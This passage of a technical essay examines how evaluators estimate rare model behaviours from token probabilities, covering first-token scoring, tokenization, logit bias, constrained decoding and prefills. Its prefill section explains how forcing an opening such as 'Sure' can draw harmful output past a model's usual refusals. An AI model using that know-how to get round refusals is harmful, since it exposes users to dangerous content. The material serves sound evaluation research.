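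Sampling the first token at a temperature of 0.5 makes the ratio even more misleading. The ratio of "Yes" to "No" rises to 16, but "I" now begins 91% of answers, so agreement falls from 20% to 7% if the shares in the third column stay the same.

If "Yes" and "No" instead had the probabilities of tokens A and B, 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, their ratio would still be 4. But a token can't contribute more to a behaviour than its own probability, so "Yes" would hardly affect the total probability of agreement unless agreement were about as rare as "Yes" itself. If the model agreed twice in ten million answers, for example, "Yes" could account for about half of them. To establish that agreement is this rare, the evaluator would have to know that "Sure" and every other agreeing opening are just as rare as "Yes", and that answers starting with "I" almost never turn into agreement. The ratio of "Yes"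 to "No" gives no information about either.

It could still work as an indirect sign if the probabilities of all the agreeing openings rose and fell together from prompt to prompt, much as those of "eight" and "nine" rose with that of "seven" in Madl's experiments. Someone would have to test that over many prompts.

### Competition between surface forms

Wordings of the same idea take probability from each other, because all the probabilities have to add up to 1. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but a model gives a much higher probability to "bathtub", which isn't on it. "Puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath", even if the model gives most of its probability to some kind of bath. In another example,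 about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

The effect can be much larger than a factor of 4. GPT-3 assigned a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, and about −20 to "it was 3:30AM". The first is about 55 times as likely, though the two reasons are equally good. Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the task and measured the log-probability of the bar closing given each reason, which was about −12 in both cases.

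Their remedy is to subtract how likely the answer is in general:

score = ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | a generic lead-in such as "because").

On most datasets, this scoring rule did better than the others they tried. They attribute the gain to removing competition, but I am less confident in that explanation than in the gain itself.

 

The reversed version of COPA, a test about causes and effects, removes competition between wordings completely, because the model scores the same sentence after each option. On that version, the largest GPT-3 model's uncorrected probabilities gave the right answer 83.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% on the original and 89.2% on the original with the correction. The reversed questions are phrased less naturally, which may have lowered accuracy. The correction probably also helps by cancelling the effect of word frequency.

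According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition can't change which option wins when the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options have 60% and 25%, the other 15% can't close a gap of 35 points. For A and B, the gap is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ and nearly all the probability lies elsewhere, so two tail tokens never meet this condition.

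### First tokens and written answers

First-token probabilities can be misleading even for multiple-choice questions, where an answer such as "C" has few wordings. Evaluators often take the letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. If a chat model would start with "Sure" or refuse, as it may, this method ranks letters that the model wasn't about to write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable answer letter with the full written answer in six chat models. They used 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten different orders. They trained a classifier that read the written answers with 99% accuracy. The letter and the written answer disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b and 13.3% for Llama2-70b. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but a considerable part remained when they were excluded.

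The prompt also easily swayed the first token. When the instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C", Llama2-70b's top letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under another instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama2-7b's written and first-token answers disagreed on 51.4% of questions, but their accuracy differed by about six points (41.0% for written answers, 34.9% for first tokens). In many of the disagreements, both answers must have been wrong. Similar average scores are therefore weak evidence that first tokens match what the model writes on any given question. Llama2-7b also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of the test, but the first-token method still produced a letter each time.

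A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust than first tokens to changes in the prompt. The two were about equally robust only in a version of Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

A first token that matches an answer option may not be the model's answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that "A" may begin "A possible answer could be C". Scoring Gemma-2-9B by its first tokens gave 33.9% accuracy on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Adding an instruction about the answer format raised this to 70.2%, so the low score mostly reflected how the model began its answers rather than how much it knew. Qwen-2-7B already scored 68.9% without the instruction, and adding it made almost no difference.

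### Newer models

Newer models still have this problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five chat models, including Qwen3.5-9B, had given to factual questions. They then measured the probability of the same words after different prompts. The average score per token was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. This is probably because a bare question also makes full-sentence answers likely, which leaves less probability for the short answer.

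The prompt also changed which answers scored higher. A correct answer outscored an incorrect one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, and little from whether "Answer:" appeared in the user's message or the model's. The models had actually given these answers, so the results don't show how much tail ratios would change.

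*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) comes closer to testing what an unlikely first token leads to. The researchers forced models to start with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and checked whether the answers were correct. Gemma4-31B-it gave nearly all its probability to one first token, but its accuracy was almost the same whichever token it started with. P(behaviour | x, t) in the sum therefore hardly depended on t, and even a huge ratio between two first tokens was almost no help in predicting whether an answer would be correct. The first token mattered more in one base model, where accuracy fell from 70.0% for the most likely token to 55.3% for the twentieth. It may also matter more for harmful requests, where starting with "Sure" can commit a model to helping.

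### When a chain of thought comes first

An evaluator can read the ratio at two points in a reasoning model's output, and both have problems. The first is immediately after the prompt. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) examines a case where the prompt ends with "Let me think step by step." but the evaluator scores the answer letters at the next position. This measures the probability that the model gives an answer without thinking, which can differ from the probability that it gives the same answer after thinking.

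The second place is after the chain of thought, where the answer is often nearly settled. Suppose 99.9% of a model's chains lead towards refusal, and "Yes" then has a probability of one in a million. The other 0.1% lead towards agreement, and "Yes" then has 99%. Over all chains, the probability of "Yes" is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00099,

about a thousand times what the evaluator will probably see after a single chain. Sampling 100 chains would miss the rare kind 90% of the time. Averaging the log-probabilities over many chains doesn't help either, because the common chains dominate that average. The evaluator has to average the probabilities themselves, and needs enough samples to include the rare chains. This brings back the counting problem that log-probabilities were supposed to avoid.

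There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is in real models. Kim and Kang ran Qwen3.5-9B with thinking switched off, and list reasoning before the answer as future work. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that on maths problems the probabilities of individual tokens can be very close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, and that patterns over the whole chain of reasoning are a better guide to whether the answer is right. Access is another obstacle. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, could use the log-probabilities of answer letters for GPT-4o but not for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

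### One string, many tokenizations

A tokenizer splits a text in one standard way, called the canonical tokenization. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model could also write "Tok", "en", "s". In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 ways to tokenize this word and over 10²⁶⁷ ways to tokenize their paper's abstract. They prove that computing a text's exact total probability across all its tokenizations is #P-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

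They estimated it by importance sampling. A program builds the string one token at a time, choosing only among tokens that keep the spelling right, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If q(v) is the chance that the program produces the sequence v, then

P(s) ≈ average of p(v) / q(v) over the sampled sequences.

For most strings, the estimate was very close to the probability of the canonical tokenization alone, so an evaluator can usually ignore the others. But for the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization had only 0.04% of the word's probability in the small model Gemma-2B, while another had 99.5%. Scoring only the canonical one would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of 2,500, an error of 7.8 in the log-ratio. The same might happen with an unusual chemical name.

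Geh and colleagues also found that including other tokenizations could raise accuracy, for example from 30.8% to 33.1% for Llama2-7B on the science questions of OpenBookQA. But this gain depended on stopping after a well-chosen number of samples, before the estimate had settled, so it isn't evidence that the canonical probability is wrong. Later work, such as *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025), studies other ways to estimate the sum over tokenizations.

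More ordinary details, such as spacing, probably cause more trouble. "Yes" with a leading space is a different token from "Yes" without one, and Kim and Kang note that which one comes first depends on the preceding text. An evaluator who looks up the wrong one may find a very low probability for a word the model is about to write.

A short answer can also be the beginning of a longer one. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) accounts for this in models that write numbers digit by digit. The probability of "23" is that of "2" times that of "3" after "2", and "2" counts as an answer only if the model stops there, since otherwise its probability would include that of "20". The study also excludes any case in which the valid answers among the top five tokens have less than 90% of the probability. That rule would exclude the case of A and B, which together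 have 0.000014%.

### Scoring a string of several tokens

When answers have several tokens, an evaluator has to choose how to combine their log-probabilities, and the choice can change which answer scores higher. For example, a harmful answer might have three tokens with log-probabilities of −9, −1 and −0.5, and a harmless one six tokens with −8, −2, −1, −1, −0.5 and −0.5. The harmful answer has the higher total (−10.5 against −13) but the lower average per token (−3.5 against about −2.2).

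| Rule | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −10.5 | −13.0 | Harmful, by a factor of 12 |
| Mean per token | −3.5 | −2.2 | Harmless, by a factor of 3.8 |
| First token only | −9.0 | −8.0 | Harmless, by a factor of 2.7 |

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of writing exactly these tokens, so it is the only one of the three that belongs in the formula for a behaviour. It penalises long answers, which is correct here because a long answer has more alternatives. The first token's probability covers every answer that begins with that token, including answers with a different meaning.

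The mean log-probability per token isn't the log-probability of any event. Adding six predictable tokens at −0.1 each to the harmful answer would raise its mean from −3.5 to −1.2, even though the longer answer is less likely. Taking the mean also doesn't reliably remove the effect of length, as the false correlation among Qwen3's numbers showed.

Still, the mean is popular because it often picks better answers. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that if tokens are roughly equally common, the number of tokens is a rough measure of how rare the whole string is, so dividing by it partly corrects for rarity. Their results for the largest GPT-3 model show that no rule wins everywhere:

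| Test | Sum | Mean per token | Corrected for general likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The rule also affects calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence. In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) compared the three rules above with two others, the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities and the lowest token probability. The choice of rule changed a model's ECE by 0.15 to 0.29. This is a very large effect, since an ECE of 0.29 would mean that confidence is off by 29 percentage points on average.

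Sneiderman's summary refers to a paper in preparation, "Calibration Under API Logprob Truncation". *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, which appears to be the same paper under a new title, reports the same range. It also finds that seeing only the top few log-probabilities changes ECE by at most 0.00006 on four-option questions. That is reassuring for likely answers, but not for tail tokens such as A and B.

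Kim and Kang found a smaller effect when they switched between averaging over an answer's tokens and using only the first token. The switch changed the difference in expected calibration error between token probabilities and the confidence that models state in words by about 0.05 to 0.06, whereas changing the prompt changed it by 0.29. They compared only these two rules, and only on short answers, which probably explains much of the difference from Sneiderman's range.

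### Does a likelier answer mean anything?

Even a correctly computed string probability may not give evaluators the information they need. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that answers with higher probabilities are often more likely to be correct when compared across different questions, but that probability was a poor guide to correctness among several answers to the same prompt. A log-ratio within one context likewise compares responses to the same prompt.

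Grouping answers by meaning works better, at least for likely answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) samples many answers to a question, has a language model reduce each to its meaning, and counts the groups. If 70% of the answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. For certain types of question, this confidence matched accuracy surprisingly well. The method directly estimates the total probability across wordings, but it fails for very rare behaviours because it relies on counting samples.

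These scores may not predict behaviour. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured models' values on survey questions in three ways: from the probabilities of the option letters, from the mean per-token probability of the full options, and from sampled text. All three measurements shifted considerably when the researchers changed the prompt's style or the order and labels of the options. The researchers then described everyday situations, such as a spouse suggesting that elderly parents move in, and asked the models to rate possible actions. The measured values correlated only weakly with these ratings. A rating is still an answer to a question, so the measured values could be even more weakly related to what a model would do when acting on someone's behalf.

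## Logit biasing, constrained decoding and prefilled answers

An evaluator can make a rare answer common by altering a language model's logits before the sampling program draws each token. Logit biasing adds a chosen number to some tokens' logits. Constrained decoding forbids every token that would break a rule, which amounts to adding minus infinity to its logit. A prefill is text that the evaluator writes as the start of the model's answer, and it works like a constraint that permits only one token at each of the first steps. Any of these methods can make a model emit A or B in almost every run. The resulting frequencies depend on both the model and the evaluator's intervention, and fairly simple arithmetic separates the two effects.

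### Adding a number to a logit

Let b(i) be the bias on token i, which is zero for every token the evaluator leaves alone. Applying the softmax to z(i) + b(i) gives

p′(i) = p(i) × exp(b(i)) / (sum of p(j) × exp(b(j)) over every token j).

All tokens share the denominator, so for two tokens

new log-ratio = old log-ratio + b(A) − b(B).

Adding an equal bias of any size to the logits of A and B leaves their probability ratio unchanged. Unequal biases b(A) and b(B) multiply the ratio by exp(b(A) − b(B)). The evaluator chose both biases, so they can recover the original ratio by dividing by that factor.

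| Bias on A | Bias on B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.06 |
| 15 | 15 | 25% | 6.2% | 4.06 |
| 15 | 17 | 18% | 33% | 0.55 |
| 25 | 25 | 80% | 20% | 4.06 |

Adding the same bias to both tokens can bring them into the top 20, which is usually the most an interface reports. In the second row, B has a probability of 6.2%. At most 16 tokens can be that likely, so B must be in the top 20. The interface would return log probabilities of −1.38 for A and −2.78 for B, which still differ by 1.4.

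The evaluator can also recover the original probabilities with the help of a likely token R that has no bias:

ln p(A) = ln p′(A) − b(A) + ln p(R) − ln p′(R).

If R has a probability of 60% without the bias and 41% with it, this gives −1.38 − 15 + 0.38 = −16.0 for A, as it should.

An interface that returns only text is enough to estimate the ratio. With a bias of 25 on both tokens, nearly every draw is A or B, so estimating the ratio with a relative error of 10% takes about 630 draws instead of the 4.5 billion needed without the bias.

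The first method works only if the server computes the log-probabilities it returns after adding the bias. An evaluator can check this by biasing a likely token and seeing whether its log-probability changes. Very large biases can also cause rounding errors. If the server adds 100 to the logits in BF16, A's logit becomes exactly 104, but B's rounds from 102.6 to 102.5, and the ratio comes out as 4.5. If the server applies the bias at every step, a first A will probably be followed by another, so only the first token gives a clean measurement.

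Biasing is therefore a good way to measure a ratio, but it does nothing to show that the ratio is important. Someone who saw only the runs with a bias of 25 might conclude that the model strongly favours A. The 80% combines the model's ratio of 4 with the evaluator's decision to rule out practically everything else. (A bias can also differ for every token in the vocabulary, as it does when it comes from a second model's logits.)

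### What providers still offer

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a bias setting that ranges from −100 to 100 and another setting that returns up to 20 log-probabilities per position. According to the page, a bias between −1 and 1 should noticeably change how often a token appears, and a bias of 100 should make the model choose it exclusively. The guidance on small biases applies to fairly likely tokens. For a token as rare as A, a bias of 1 raises the frequency from one draw in 9 million to one in 3.3 million, which is too small a change to notice.

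Whether these settings work depends on the model, and the older models that returned log-probabilities are being retired. OpenAI listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano. It listed no shutdown date for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

For newer models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so outside evaluators can't get log-probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning, so evaluators can still measure ratios on these models, but only for answers given without a chain of thought.

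The guide doesn't mention logit bias. In August 2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed both logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning models.

Open models are easier to study. Weights & Biases, a company that hosts them, still had settings for logit bias and log-probabilities in its interface in May 2026. An evaluator who runs an open model on their own machine can read every logit directly, so they don't need logit bias.

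### Masking and rescaling

Developers use constrained decoding when another program has to read the model's output, for example as a database query or as JSON, a common data format. They usually write the rule as a formal grammar, which defines exactly which strings are valid. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string. The sampling program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (this is the mask) and divides each remaining probability by their total:

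q(i) = p(i) / (total probability of the permitted tokens).

It then draws a token from q, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose constrained decoding permits only two one-token answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.000003 and 0.000001. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 75% and 25%. Without the constraint, the model would give one of these answers about four times in a million. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 20% would also be rescaled to 75% and 25%, so the constrained probabilities don't show whether the model would usually give one of the permitted answers or almost never would.

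The total that the program divides by distinguishes the cases. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) treat this total as a key diagnostic in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. They note that its negative logarithm equals the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the original one. The divergence is 0.2 nats when the options have 80% of the original probability and 12.4 nats when they have four millionths of it. A forced choice reported without this total omits the fact that matters most for interpreting it.

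Unfortunately, some interfaces now hide this number. GPT-6 Astra supports Structured Outputs, OpenAI's feature for making answers fit a given format, but returns no log-probabilities. An evaluator can make it choose between two options a thousand times and count the results without learning how much probability the options had together without the constraint. The evaluator can check this by running the same prompt a few dozen times with no constraint. If the options have 80% of the probability, most of the free answers will match one of them. If none of the answers do, the forced choice was between things the model rarely writes.

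Listing the permitted answers in the prompt also helps, because it usually makes them much more likely. But it changes the context, which may change the ratio between the two options.

The 75% can be taken at face value in one situation, when the deployed agent has to pick its next action from a fixed list enforced by a mask. If the evaluator uses the same prompt and mask as the deployed agent, the agent will choose the first option three times out of four, however unlikely both options were before masking. This tendency is a property of the model and the mask together, so it would be wrong to attribute it to a chatbot that runs the same model without a mask.

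### Dead ends that a mask can't foresee

Masking at least preserves the ratio between the options when each is a single token, but it may not when they are longer. Suppose a form allows only "I accept" and "Decline". The model starts with "I" 90% of the time, but it nearly always goes on to say something like "I can't agree to this", and only once in a thousand times does it continue with "accept" and then stop. It starts with "Decline" 10% of the time, and stops there half the time.

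| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share with masking | True conditional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Decline | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | 98.2% |

At the first step, the mask permits both tokens because either can lead to a valid answer, and the program picks "I" 90% of the time. At the second step, the mask permits only "accept", which therefore gets 100%, even when the model would have continued "I" into a refusal. The constrained model therefore accepts in nine runs out of ten. If one ran the model freely and kept only the valid answers, 98.2% of them would be "Decline".

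The probability of a first token t, given that the whole answer is valid, is proportional to p(t) × c(t), where c(t) is the probability that the model produces a valid answer if it continues freely after t. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang et al., 2024) calls c(t) the expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect sets every nonzero c(t) to 1. The resulting error in the log-ratio of two first tokens is the difference between their log c values. Here that difference is 6.2, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 500.

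Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000, which contradicts the prompt.

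*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner version, in which the model assigns equal probability to all 32 five-digit binary strings. The grammar permits 17 of them, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends Park and colleagues' analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a program propose several tokens for the model to check.

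An evaluator with a short list of possible answers can avoid the problem by calculating the probability of each complete answer. Multiplying the answer's token probabilities, including that of the token that ends it, gives 0.0009 for "I accept" and 0.05 for "Decline". Dividing each by their sum gives the correct probabilities, 1.8% and 98.2%, without sampling. Open-ended rules, such as "any valid database query", allow too many answers for this method. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that exact conditioning is then generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations.

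### Corrections

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which means running the model freely and discarding invalid answers. It is exact but often very slow. When Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files that fit a certain grammar, 2 of 500 attempts succeeded (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*). For the options with a combined probability of four in a million, one valid answer would take 250,000 attempts on average.

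Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts out as ordinary masking and learns from its own samples. After it produces "I accept" once, it records that 99.9% of the probability after "I" went to invalid text and lowers its estimate of c("I") from 1 to 0.001. After it produces "Decline", it lowers its estimate for that token to 0.5, and from then on it samples the two answers in the right proportions. Longer answers have far more branches to learn about. The researchers ran 2,000 samples of Mistral-7B on each of 36 problems and compared an average over each problem's samples with the value implied by the model's own distribution. The sum of the squared errors fell from 2.259 to 1.242 on string-manipulation problems and from 1.852 to 0.802 on bit-operation problems. It rose from 0.109 to 0.159 on six sentence-parsing problems, though six are too few to conclude much from. On some problems, ASAp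 had hardly converged after 2,000 samples.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked sample and improve it in steps. At each step, their program cuts the answer off at a random point, writes a new ending with masking, and accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. The unknown total probability of all valid answers cancels out because the rule uses only a ratio of two probabilities, just as the normaliser cancels out of a log-ratio. After ten steps, the divergence from the target was 2.1 to 5.1 times smaller than with masking alone, depending on how the program chose the cutting point.

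In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) point out that several of these methods differ only in how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back one token, and ASAp goes back to the beginning. Their own method usually goes back to a recent point where the model was uncertain, which sacrifices some accuracy for speed.

Another group of methods assigns weights to the samples. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed running many partial answers side by side, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) developed this further in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Each step contributes the total probability of the permitted tokens, the total that masking divides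 by, and an answer's weight is the product of these totals. In 1,000 masked runs of the form, about 900 would give "I accept" with a weight of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.9, and about 100 would give "Decline" with a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 50. The weighted share of "I accept" is then 0.9/50.9, or 1.8%.

The weights can only correct for answers that appear in the sample. Loula and colleagues mostly used ten partial answers at a time. With ten runs of the form, there is a 35% chance that none starts with "Decline", and the weighted result would then be 100% "I accept". They mention that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the masked and true distributions, so the correction is least reliable when masking distorts the distribution most.

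Lipkin and colleagues made the weights cheaper to compute. Checking a rule against more than 100,000 tokens at every step can be slow, so their program draws a token from the model's own distribution and checks only that one. If the token breaks the rule, the program removes it from the list and draws again. After the first success it keeps going until it has a second one, and it estimates the total permitted probability as

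(1 − probability of the tokens it removed before the first success) / (1 + number of tokens it removed altogether).

If the sampler removed two tokens with a combined probability of 60% before the first success, and one more before the second, the estimate is 0.4/4, or 0.1. The estimates are exactly right on average, though any single one is rough. The program typically had to check only two or three tokens per step. On one task, the sampler took 0.13 seconds per answer, compared with 6.9 seconds for full masking.

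Both groups tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the tasks below. The scores measure accuracy, except for the molecule scores, which measure how closely the molecules resemble drugs.

| Task | Masking (Loula and colleagues) | Corrected | Masking (Lipkin and colleagues) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| Molecules | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
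| Inferring an agent's goal | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.180 | 0.528 |
| JSON documents | | | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Text patterns | | | 0.993 | 0.990 |

Loula and colleagues call their gains from the weights modest. The two largest gains in the table are hard to attribute to a better distribution alone. On the goal task, Lipkin and colleagues' rule included a simulation of a plan known to be correct, so dropping answers that broke the rule also dropped wrong ones. On the JSON task, the score measured only whether the document was valid, and the parser could not detect some errors until late in the document. The corrected version also used five answers at a time rather than one.

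Özgü and colleagues avoid extra sampling by training a small program, on 1,000 free answers per grammar, to predict c(t) from the parser's internal state and the candidate token. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of its prediction to the logit of each permitted token, so the correction is itself a logit bias. On average, this reduced the divergence to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and generation took at most 25% longer. But if only four answers in a million are valid, 1,000 free answers will almost certainly include no valid one to train on.

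These experiments cover code, queries and other formal languages, and Loula and colleagues suspect that masking distorts ordinary prose more. Forcing a model to choose between agreeing and refusing involves ordinary prose, so the distortion could be larger there than the modest gains suggest.

### What a perfect correction would leave open

These methods are all meant to produce the model's own distribution with the invalid answers removed and the rest rescaled. Özgü and colleagues state that no method, including theirs, modifies the model's distribution. For the options with probabilities of three in a million and one in a million, rescaling gives 75% and 25%, which masking already produces. A perfect correction would leave these figures unchanged, and the evaluator would still not know why the first option is three times as likely.

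Word frequency or competition between wordings could explain the ratio, and a corrected sampler would reproduce either effect. The correction is worth making because it removes an error introduced by the sampling program, but it can't make an uninformative ratio informative about the model's dispositions.

To test when a model's own distribution is a good guide, Loula and colleagues measured how strongly an answer's weight, after correction for the grammar alone, correlated with its score. The correlation was 0.81 for database queries and between 0.14 and 0.22 for the goal, molecule and data science tasks. The unaided model scored 0.53 on the database queries and between 0.06 and 0.21 on the others, so its probabilities were most useful on the task it could already do. Four tasks can't establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that probabilities may be a poor guide in forced choices in the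 tail, where the model assigns every option a low probability.

Matching the model's distribution more closely isn't always useful either. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used samples from their method to test database software for bugs. The version whose samples matched the model's distribution least closely produced the tests that ran the most code, though the differences were small.

### Prefilled answers

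A prefill constrains the model more than a mask does, because the evaluator writes the start of the answer and the model chooses only what follows. In Anthropic's interface, a developer prefills an answer by ending the request with an assistant message, which a model that supports prefilling then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended the technique for skipping introductions and enforcing formats such as JSON. In one of its examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour, and the prefill is a statement that an AI assistant has no favourite colour, followed by "But". If the prefill went on with "if I had to pick, it would be", the model would almost certainly name a colour, but that would be weak evidence that it has a favourite.

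Outside evaluators can no longer use prefills on some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that contain a prefill, as Claude Fable 5 did, and also rejects requests that force the model to use a tool. Anyone who runs an open model can still prefill its answers.

With x for the prompt and f for the prefill, the probability that the model would write f by itself and then show a behaviour is

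P(f | x) × P(behaviour | x, f).

A prefill test measures the probability of harmful output once the opening tokens are in place. The result is the same whether the model would write those tokens itself one time in ten or one time in a trillion. Forcing tokens can therefore produce a high rate of harmful output from a model that very rarely produces it when writing freely.

The forced text also changes what the model has to predict, because an answer that opens with eager agreement resembles different texts from one that opens with a refusal. As a toy example, suppose that one in a million texts that begin like this conversation is a story about an assistant that agrees to everything. The next word is "Sure" half the time in the story and once in ten million times in the other texts. The total probability of "Sure" is then about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ of that comes from the story. Once the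 evaluator has written "Sure", the probability that the text is the story rises from one in a million to 83%, so what follows is mostly evidence about how the model writes that story. Real models may not separate such patterns so neatly, but the example shows how a single unlikely word can move a model into a context that it would hardly ever enter by itself.

### The case for prefill tests

One good reason to run these tests anyway is that they show what a model can produce. If a model writes accurate instructions for something dangerous after a forced opening, it has the knowledge, and only its usual refusals keep that knowledge from users. An evaluator who saw only refusals couldn't tell this model from one that doesn't know the answer. A failure is less conclusive, since the model might have succeeded after a different opening.

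These methods also show how a model behaves once an answer has started badly, which matters because this happens in real use. A model that answers billions of queries will occasionally sample an unlikely first token, and people who run open models can write any opening they like. In these situations, a model that starts with "Sure" and then declines is safer than one that goes on to comply.

Prefill tests can provide some evidence of safety. A behaviour's overall probability is the average of its probabilities after each possible first token, weighted by how likely each token is, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the behaviour followed at most 1% of the time after every first token, its overall probability would be at most 1%. Nobody can test every token, but if the tested tokens covered 99.9% of the probability, the remaining 0.1% would raise the bound only to about 1.1%.

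High rates are much harder to interpret. In the toy example, suppose 80% of the answers that begin with "Sure" are harmful. Multiplying by the probability of "Sure" shows that the model gives a harmful answer with this opening about once in two million runs. This is a useful lower limit on the overall rate of harmful answers, but the 80% alone would have suggested a far higher rate. For longer prefills the limit soon becomes useless. A forced sentence of twenty tokens can easily have a probability below 10⁻²⁰, and a lower limit that small rules out almost nothing.

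### The case against reading them as inclination

The main objection is that the evaluator has made part of the choice that the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a model helps with a dubious request when forced to start with "Yes" and refuses the same request when forced to start with "No". If the first result showed an inclination to help, the second would be equally good evidence of an inclination to refuse. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing how likely the model was to start with each word on its own, which neither test measures.

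A prefill test can reveal a real disposition, just as a glass that takes a blow to break is still fragile. But the disposition it reveals is to continue an answer that has begun in a certain way, not to begin one that way. On the proportion account, a model has a general tendency to help with dubious requests only if that tendency appears in a suitable share of the contexts that matter, and a context that the evaluator wrote counts for as much as the situations it represents. That may be a lot for an open model that anyone can prefill. If a model's interface rejects prefills, the context mainly represents the model's own rare slips, and P(f | x) measures how rare they are.

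Comparing two models requires the same care. If both continue a forced opening with harmful text 80% of the time, but one gives the opening a probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion, they are equally bad at recovering from it. But when the opening isn't forced, the first model will produce this kind of harmful answer a million times as often.

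## Amplifying the logit differences between two models

A logit bias is useful only if the evaluator already knows which tokens to raise. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) instead choose the tokens by comparing two models. They take a model before and after some stage of training, measure how training changed every logit, and exaggerate the change. If training made a harmful answer slightly more likely, the exaggerated version may give it often enough for someone to notice. Researchers now also call the method logit diff amplification.

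The formula for amplifying logit differences is older than the technique's current name. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 2021 method for making generated text less toxic, and note that image generators use the same formula to follow prompts more closely.

### Which tokens gain

Let z_before(i) and z_after(i) be the logits of token i in the earlier and later model. Then

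amplified logit = z_after(i) + α × (z_after(i) − z_before(i)),

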